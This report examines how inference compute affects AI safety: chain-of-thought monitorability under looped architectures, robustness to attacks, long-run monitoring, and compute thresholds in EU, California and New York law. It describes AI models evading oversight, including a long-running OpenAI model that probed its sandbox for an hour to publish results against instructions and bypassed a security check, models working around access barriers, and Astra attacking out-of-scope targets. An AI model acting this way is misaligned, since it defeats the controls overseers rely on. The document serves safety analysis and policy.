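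Pachocki's argument about depth is sound but limited. As *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains, running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as running 64 layers once, so a looped network isn't inherently harder to monitor than an unlooped one of the same depth. Astra still writes a chain of thought, and OpenAI has published examples.

However, his comparison is with GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so it does not show how much deeper Astra is than Sol. Even a factor of two may matter. The same post cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long without written reasoning. On that estimate, a model with twice the depth could do tasks about six times as long. The post's author has little confidence in the estimate's exact number and expects extra loops to help less than extra layers.

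The researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops later. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with about 32 loops on average and could run it with 64. If Astra's loop count could be increased in a similar way, buyers of inference compute could pay for more reasoning without adding any text for a monitor to read.

There is some evidence against a rapid move in that direction. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that the largest published looped model, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two loops, which suggests that fewer loops are more efficient. But this comes from a literature summary that an AI model wrote for the post, and it may not apply to the largest commercial systems. Several of the experts in Kahn's article were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique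 and taking it further.

The reported technique may not have caused the measured decline. OpenAI was "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but was still investigating the cause. Pachocki likewise attributed the general decline in monitorability to other causes, which he had not yet described. OpenAI promised "additional chain-of-thought monitoring" for Astra, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* calls vague. More monitoring can catch more of what a model writes, but it can't recover reasoning the model never wrote down.

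### Whether more reasoning makes a model keep its rules

A model that reasons for longer has more time to notice that a request conflicts with its rules. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by giving OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more compute for reasoning, with no special training against attacks. The extra reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks. In many cases, the share of successful attacks approached zero as compute grew, but there were important exceptions.

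Even a large improvement in robustness may not stop an attacker who can retry. If longer reasoning cuts the attacker's chance of success per attempt from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that extra compute can also make smaller open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, more robust. But they also found that if the intermediate reasoning steps are accessible, more compute consistently makes the models less robust. A plausible reason is that each extra passage of reasoning is another chance to write something harmful, even if the final answer is a refusal.

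Developers therefore have to let monitors read the reasoning without exposing it to attackers. A company can do both by hiding the reasoning from customers, but customers then have to rely on the company to monitor it. Anyone who runs an open model can read everything it writes.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that the benefit varies because inference compute helps more when the components of an attack resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, extra compute consistently added more robustness to models that were already more robust, and model size did not explain the difference. The practical advice is to train a model against attacks first, rather than rely on a larger inference budget to make up for poor robustness, since even light training against attacks should increase what the model gains from longer reasoning.

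These three studies date from 2025 and concern people who try to misuse a model. Tests from 2026 on models that break rules while doing ordinary work give less reason to rely on reasoning for safety. In one OpenAI test, the model runs into a barrier while working, such as a message denying it access. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra did so in 19%. Extensive reasoning therefore did not stop Sol, but the comparison doesn't show whether either model would have done better or worse with less.

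AISI's tests of Astra, which OpenAI summarises in the same document, show more directly that a model can think about a rule and still break it. AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where it seemed to have internet access by accident. In a subset of runs likely to produce violations, Astra considered the limits of its task every time, but often went on to attack targets outside them. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, runs with such attacks fell from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500.

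Astra often suspected that the exercise was a simulation, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. More reasoning may make this problem worse. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Longer text gives a model more room to mention a suspicion it would have had anyway, so suspicion itself may have increased by less than these figures suggest. Either way, good behaviour at high effort is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use.

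### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

A model that misbehaves on a long task may go wrong differently each time or pursue the same wrong aim in every run. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) calls the first kind of error incoherent, and measures it as the share of total error that comes from variation between runs:

incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Suppose an agent should order 100 parts. If it orders 119, 120 and 121 in three runs, it is consistently about 20 too high, and its incoherence is about 0.2%. If it orders 80, 100 and 120, it is right on average, and its incoherence is 100%. For software tasks, the researchers recorded which unit tests each attempt passed, so they could tell whether repeated attempts failed the same tests.

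Incoherence rose significantly the longer models reasoned about a question, both for leading models and for the Qwen3 family. On this evidence, failures after long reasoning look more like accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

However, the models chose how long to reason. A hard question can cause both long reasoning and scattered errors, so the finding does not show that a larger budget would make errors on a given question more scattered.

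How an overseer should test depends on whether errors are consistent or scattered. An error that appears in every run will probably show up in a few trials, while one that appears in 2% of runs has about a two-thirds chance of not showing up in 20 trials. A vote among several runs can remove scattered errors from an answer, but it can't undo an action an agent took in one of those runs, such as deleting the wrong database.

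### OpenAI's long-running model

The best public account of misconduct on long runs is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). It describes an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had earlier disproved a conjecture by Erdős. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw behaviour that its existing tests had not caught, and it suspended access.

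In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub. Its sandbox, a restricted environment, should have blocked the submission. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up on the submission.

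In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a security check stopped it, it found a way around the check. It wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this, so a monitor that read the text in time could have caught it.

These runs don't look incoherent, since the model worked steadily towards one result. But *The Hot Mess of AI* compares many runs of the same task, while OpenAI describes individual runs and does not report how often other runs went the same way. Both accounts could be right, because a model may make different errors in different runs and still pursue each one with great persistence.

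OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was no longer enough, because each action can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. It built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer.

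To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Outsiders might rate one of the missed actions as more serious, a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine if it had not timed out. OpenAI gives no detection rates, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. The company restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

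### Separating length from permissions

A long run gives an agent more opportunities to do something wrong, so even a tiny risk per step adds up. The risk per step can also rise as the run gets longer, for example if the agent stops taking an earlier instruction into account. The agent's tools and permissions determine how much harm a wrong step can do.

The time limit and the weakness in the sandbox both mattered in the Slack case. The model would probably not have found the weakness in ten minutes, and the full hour would not have helped if the weakness hadn't been there. The conflicting instructions were a third cause, and removing them would have had no downside.

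OpenAI has measured the effect of one rule on its own. It gave models tasks in simulated workplaces, with and without a policy that tells them when to ask the user for approval. The table shows how often they caused unintended harm:

| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all kinds of harm | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| Astra, all kinds of harm | 3.4% | 3.0% |
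| Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

A page of policy instructions cut the harm from Sol by more than half. Astra had less room to improve, and its rate of leaking data did not fall (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). The policy works only if the model follows it, but a payment system that refuses any transaction without a person's approval works regardless.

An overseer can measure both effects by running the same tasks with short and long limits, and with narrow and broad permissions. In this invented example, the figures are the share of runs with a serious violation:

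| | One-hour limit | Ten-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Can only read files | 1% | 2% |
| Can also send and delete | 4% | 20% |

The longer limit adds one percentage point when the agent can only read, and 16 when it can send and delete. The overseer could safely allow ten hours of reading and require a person's approval before the agent sends or deletes anything. Testing only long runs with broad permissions would have shown the 20% but not this option.

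### What to check before raising a budget

The overseer should first find out what form the extra computation takes, because longer written reasoning gives the monitor more evidence but extra loops do not. The overseer should therefore ask the provider whether the new setting changes the depth of computation per token. Outsiders can look for signs of such a change by testing what the model can do when it has to answer immediately.

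The overseer should retest the monitor at the larger compute budget, with violations planted early and late in the run. Longer runs also produce more false alarms. Suppose a monitor reads newly written text in blocks of 100,000 tokens and wrongly flags 1% of harmless blocks. It will flag about 10% of harmless runs of a million tokens, but 99% of those that reach 50 million. To get back to 10%, the overseer would have to cut the false-alarm rate per block to about a fiftieth, and a monitor that flags so few harmless blocks will miss more real violations. The overseer should also count empty or very short chains of thought separately, since finding no violations in them is only weak evidence of safe behaviour.

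The operator should next test whether the agent follows its rules. Several runs of each task at the old and new budgets will show whether violations become more common and whether the same ones recur. The test should check that the agent still obeys its first instructions late in the run, particularly after the scaffold has replaced earlier turns with a summary. If the agent will read web pages or messages from strangers, the test should include attempts to mislead it, and the operator should hide its reasoning from those strangers.

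An agent's permissions should be narrow before its compute budget goes up, and software should enforce the most important limits. Someone also has to be able to stop the agent partway through a run. If a run lasts three days and a person reviews it only at the end, even a perfect monitor's warning could go unread for three days.

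## Rules and access when capability can be bought after release

A government that wants to regulate only the most capable AI models needs a test it can apply before anyone knows what a new model can do. The EU, California and New York all use training compute. None counts the compute that customers use afterwards, so a model can stay below a legal threshold and still become more capable when someone pays for longer runs.

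### Why laws use training compute

According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, a passage explaining the reasons for an EU law, training compute is one of several ways to approximate a model's capabilities, and the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most appropriate one at present, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

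Training compute also has practical advantages as a measure. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas a capability test needs a finished model and a decision about the test budget. EU officials can therefore get early notice. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of expecting it to. A high threshold also spares small companies. A California State Assembly committee described the state's law as aimed at developers that use an extraordinary amount of compute.

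### What the three laws count

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the current EU rule, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Assembly (2026) published the bill that rewrote the act, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms the final version covers the same models as California's law.

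| | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Effect of crossing it | Officials presume that the model has high-impact capabilities, which brings "systemic risk" duties | The model is a "frontier model", with extra duties if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
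| Compute for generating training data | Counted, unless the data are public | Not mentioned separately |
| Inference compute after release | Not counted | Not counted |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the EU total. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. The guidelines exclude compute for safety tests, failed experiments and publicly available synthetic data.

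Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, using 30 trillion tokens of training data generated by another model. That other model has 50 billion active parameters and used 10¹¹ operations per token, which adds 3 × 10²⁴ operations to the new model's total and takes it over the EU threshold. If customers later use the new model to generate 30 trillion tokens, those operations don't count toward its legal total.

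California and New York count the compute used for reinforcement learning. A natural reading includes the compute used to generate the responses that the model learns from. It is less clear whether a developer must count the compute it used to generate data separately before training, so two developers could report different totals for the same work.

The EU guidelines also exclude the compute used to train a "parent" model from the total for a smaller model trained on its outputs. Suppose the parent took 10²⁶ operations, while the smaller model took 2 × 10²⁴ for its training and another 10²⁴ for generating the parent's outputs. The smaller model's total is 3 × 10²⁴, well below the EU threshold, even if it has learned much of what the parent can do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a New York clause that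 covered smaller models if the developer spent at least $5 million on transferring capabilities to them. New York dropped the clause when it adopted California's definition.

### Capability added after the count

Toby Ord set out the main objection to these thresholds in the February 2025 essay published by Forethought. A threshold works only while training compute predicts capability. Inference compute raises capability without adding to the training total, so a model below the threshold may perform as well as one above it. The law would then regulate only the second model, although both could do the same harm.

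His example is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it gets 10,000 times as much inference compute. The figures follow from his rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Four orders of magnitude of inference add 2.8, which takes the model from 10²⁴ to almost 10²⁷.

Using 10,000 times as many tokens would be very expensive for every question but not for a few important ones. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, the larger run takes 10 million. That would cost $23 at $2.30 per million tokens, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's Zero Energy range. Ord likewise expected the early problem to be someone using a very large multiple of the usual compute on a few tasks.

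Ord also acknowledged that performance often levels off before such large multiples. By October 2025, he had softened his conclusion. He still thought inference compute complicated the thresholds, but he did not think governments should necessarily abandon them. He reasoned that highly trained models benefit from inference compute too, and that the most capable models would probably still need a lot of training.

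### The reply from benchmark data

MIRI proposes an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and oversight above 10²², and prohibit post-training runs above 10²³. Those limits would not prevent dangerous models if inference compute could replace any amount of training. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tested this objection for MIRI, which has a direct interest in the result.

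He found that models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and that scores levelled off as budgets grew. He concludes that training compute still limits what a model can reach, so thresholds remain useful if they leave a margin for gains from inference.

His exchange rate is close to Ord's, but they disagree about whether a model can keep improving up to 10,000 times as much inference compute.

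The data can't settle this for long agent runs. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the models in his lower training band needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, or about 8,000 per question, whereas AISI's cyber tests allow tens of millions of tokens per attempt. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts with a verifier, and most of its benchmarks are in science, mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers. If Tillman is right that some models keep improving at a thousand times the compute per task used in training, the plateaus in ordinary benchmark runs are weak evidence of where the limit is.

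Even if the finding held perfectly, it would not show that models below a threshold are safe. Suppose a highly trained model can break into a company's network for $20 and a less trained one needs $300. The highly trained model is better at every budget, but an attacker with $300 can use either. Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on the purpose of the law. A training threshold can still identify the most advanced models, and the European Commission defines systemic risk mainly in terms of those models. It works less well if the aim is to cover every model that can cause a certain amount of harm. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

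### Inference compute inside the laboratory

A developer can also use inference compute before release, by running a model at great length and training the next one on its best answers. Ord agrees that the EU threshold counts this compute, but he worries that the EU requires oversight only when a company places the model on the European market. A company could greatly improve a model for its own use without anyone outside knowing, which would give governments and the public less time to prepare.

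Ord's precedent is AlphaGo Zero, which trained on its own search results and, after 36 hours, overtook the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. He thought it far from certain that language models could improve in this way, and noted in October 2025 that laboratories had not yet visibly succeeded. Ruiloba Portilla's data don't rule out this concern, because public benchmark results don't show how developers train their models.

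EU law allows less secrecy than Ord suggests. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider can count as having placed a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk. But the EU would have difficulty regulating a model that a company trains and uses only in the United States.

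California's law covers part of that gap. A developer has to publish a transparency report only when it makes a frontier model available to others. But a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. New York will require the same, except that the state must agree to the alternative schedule.

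These reports cost a large company little. Their main weakness is that the company assesses itself. The summaries cover catastrophic risk, which both states define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A company can leave out a large rise in capability if it judges the risk to be low. The summaries are also confidential, so outside experts can't check them.

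Both states require separate reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and usually within 72 hours in New York. The threshold for an incident is high. These rules would probably not have required a report when OpenAI's long-running model broke out of its sandbox to publish benchmark results, because nobody was hurt and the risk of a catastrophe barely rose.

Ord thinks it would be very valuable to make companies reveal what their systems can already do and what improvements they plan to make soon. A useful addition would be to have them report the most inference compute they have used on one task, and the results. A regulator could then see how far a company's internal system was ahead of its product.

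### Changing the trigger

Lawmakers could add inference compute to the legal total, but then a model's status would depend on how people use it. A customer could push a model over the threshold by starting a very long run, and the developer could not know this in advance. Forethought points out that this would shift regulation from dangerous models to dangerous uses.

Ord suggests keeping the 10²⁶ threshold and adding a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. Most models from leading developers now get that kind of training, so the lower threshold would apply to nearly all of them. A single threshold of 10²⁴ would be simpler but would cover many more companies.

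Another option is to regulate models according to what they can do in tests with a large inference budget. EU law already allows this, because the Commission can designate a model below the automatic threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in Recital 111 include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Ord adds that the EU's code of practice requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute. EU officials can therefore consider inference compute when they assess a model's risks, even though the automatic threshold doesn't count it.

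California's definition has no such route, so the legislature would have to change it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify this, and capability tests do poorly on both.

Ord also sees a case for regulating companies instead of individual models, as California's revenue test partly does. This would cover a large developer's internal work even if none of its models crossed a threshold, but it would miss a small company that runs someone else's model with a large budget.

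### Limits on individual customers

Once a model is available, restrictions on access may matter more than its legal category. Their effect depends on who wants to buy the capability:

| Buyer | Measures most likely to work | Measures least likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Spending and rate limits, tiered access | Chip controls |
| Company | Customer checks, monitoring of large jobs | Low spending limits |
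| State | Chip controls, protection of model weights | Spending limits |
| The developer itself | Reports on internal use, outside inspection | Restrictions on customers |
| Anyone holding open weights | Checks by companies that rent out chips | Any limit set by the model's developer |

A spending limit is the simplest measure for individuals, but it also blocks useful work. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and rebuilding the gotree software with Claude Opus 4.7 cost $251. A limit of $100 per task would have stopped both but allowed the fastest Zero Energy run, which cost about $50. A fixed dollar limit also weakens each year as prices fall, so a provider would need to keep lowering it or set it in tokens for each model.

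Under a rate limit of 10 million tokens a day, a run of 73 million tokens takes more than a week. This gives the provider time to notice an attack, but it also delays an honest programmer. Both kinds of limit fail if the customer opens several accounts. Independent attempts are easy to divide among accounts, and a single long run is harder to divide but still possible, because an agent can save its files and notes and continue from another account.

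Tiered access restricts particular abilities instead of the amount of compute. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and released a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests. This mainly disadvantages defenders outside the group, such as the security staff of a small hospital, who may need the same tools as an attacker to find weaknesses in their own network.

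An attacker may still find a way past the refusals, particularly with unlimited attempts. A provider can make this harder by suspending accounts after repeated suspicious requests, which works best when the provider knows who its customers are. Tiered access protects the public only until someone releases an open model with similar abilities. AISI estimates that open models are four to six months behind the frontier, which leaves defenders little time.

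### Checks on companies and large jobs

Companies have legitimate reasons to buy billions of tokens, so a low spending limit is impractical. A provider can instead verify a customer's identity, ownership and purpose before allowing very large runs. These checks delay new customers and may exclude small foreign companies or independent researchers who lack the right documents. A criminal can evade the checks by using a front company or stealing a verified customer's account.

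Monitoring catches some of what identity checks miss. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 very large jobs a day, of which five are attacks. If its monitor catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other jobs, staff have to review about 104 jobs to find four attacks. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 35 hours of work a day, which a large provider can afford. Customers would also have to accept that staff may read confidential work. Attackers can split their work into small jobs to evade a monitor that checks only large ones, so the provider needs to link jobs from the same customer.

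Ord expects customer checks to become less effective as inference compute matters more, because many more companies can supply inference than can train a leading model. An attacker refused by one provider may find another with weaker rules. Common standards would help, but they would not apply to providers in countries that refuse to adopt them.

### States, chips and open weights

A state can build its own data centres, so limits on customer accounts barely affect it, but chip controls can limit how much inference it runs. If each task needs 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once. The controls also reduce chip makers' sales and give the targeted state a reason to develop its own chips.

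They are much less useful against a small number of attacks. In the earlier example of 16 Google chips serving a 30-billion-parameter model, the chips produced about 12,000 tokens a second, or a billion a day, which is as many as 14 median Zero Energy runs. Even if a capable model needed 20 times the hardware, 320 chips would be enough for 14 such runs a day. A state that can't obtain 100,000 advanced chips may well be able to obtain a few hundred. Inference also doesn't require one enormous site, and Ord argues that this makes both export controls and data-centre monitoring less effective.

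Someone who has a model's open weights can remove the developer's restrictions and run the model on their own or rented chips. Companies that rent out chips can check their customers and look for suspicious jobs, but someone who owns enough hardware avoids these checks. The developer's strongest control is therefore the decision whether to release the weights, but withholding them deprives researchers and small companies of models they can study, adapt and run privately.

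The EU exempts some open models from certain documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would normally qualify for the exemption if it met the other conditions, even if running it for longer made it as capable as a model above the training-compute threshold for systemic risk. The EU's rules for companies that modify someone else's model also use training-compute thresholds, so a company that only runs the model for longer doesn't cross them.

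Ord expected heavy inference to make open weights less useful and less dangerous overall, because every user would pay for the extra compute. He later added an exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as obtaining information for a chemical or biological weapon. Recent prices make that exception important. By AISI's figures, a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack costs little more than a dollar with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. At that price an attacker can make many attempts, though they may all fail.

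### Fewer copies and stolen weights

In January 2025, Ryan Kidd, co-director of the AI safety research programme MATS, expected the high cost of inference to limit how many copies of a new model could run at first. He also expected smaller models to be easier to steal but costly to run. Ord made similar arguments the following month. He cited an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that a developer could run "millions" of copies on the chips used for training. If each copy needed 100 times the compute, those chips could run only tens of thousands.

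The most demanding runs have been expensive. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on attempts at open Erdős problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved only five. But for any given task, expense may not limit the number of copies for long. About three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was 61% lower, so the same money bought roughly two and a half times as many runs. Growth in hardware and software capacity relieves the limit more slowly. At the 4.6-fold yearly growth in agentic inference capacity that Epoch AI reported, capacity would take about three years to make up for a hundredfold increase in compute per task.

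Ord also thought that the first human-level systems might cost more than human workers. On METR's software tasks, successful runs at the 50% time horizon cost about 3% of what a person would. That is evidence against a long period in which capable AI is too expensive to use widely, at least in software. Kidd's expectation about the number of copies is still hard to test directly, because developers don't publish how many they run.

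His expectation about theft assumed that developers would train smaller models for longer. They have trained models that are smaller, and for longer, than the Chinchilla rule recommends, but mixture-of-experts models complicate the expectation. A thief would have to copy all 753 billion parameters of a model built like GLM-5.2, but the cost of running it would depend mostly on the 40 billion active ones. Such a model is harder to steal and cheaper to run than a standard model with a parameter count between those two figures.

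GLM-5.2's weights take up 753 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Copying a closed model of that size takes less than two hours at a gigabit per second, but about a week if the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second. The limit also slows legitimate transfers, and it doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a storage device.

The cost of running stolen weights deters some thieves more than others. At $168 per run, a company selling a million runs a month would pay $168 million a month to run the model, so getting the weights for free would save it only part of the cost. A criminal who wanted ten runs would pay $1,680. The stolen copy would also lack the provider's spending limits, customer checks and monitoring, so it would be most valuable to the people those measures are meant to stop.
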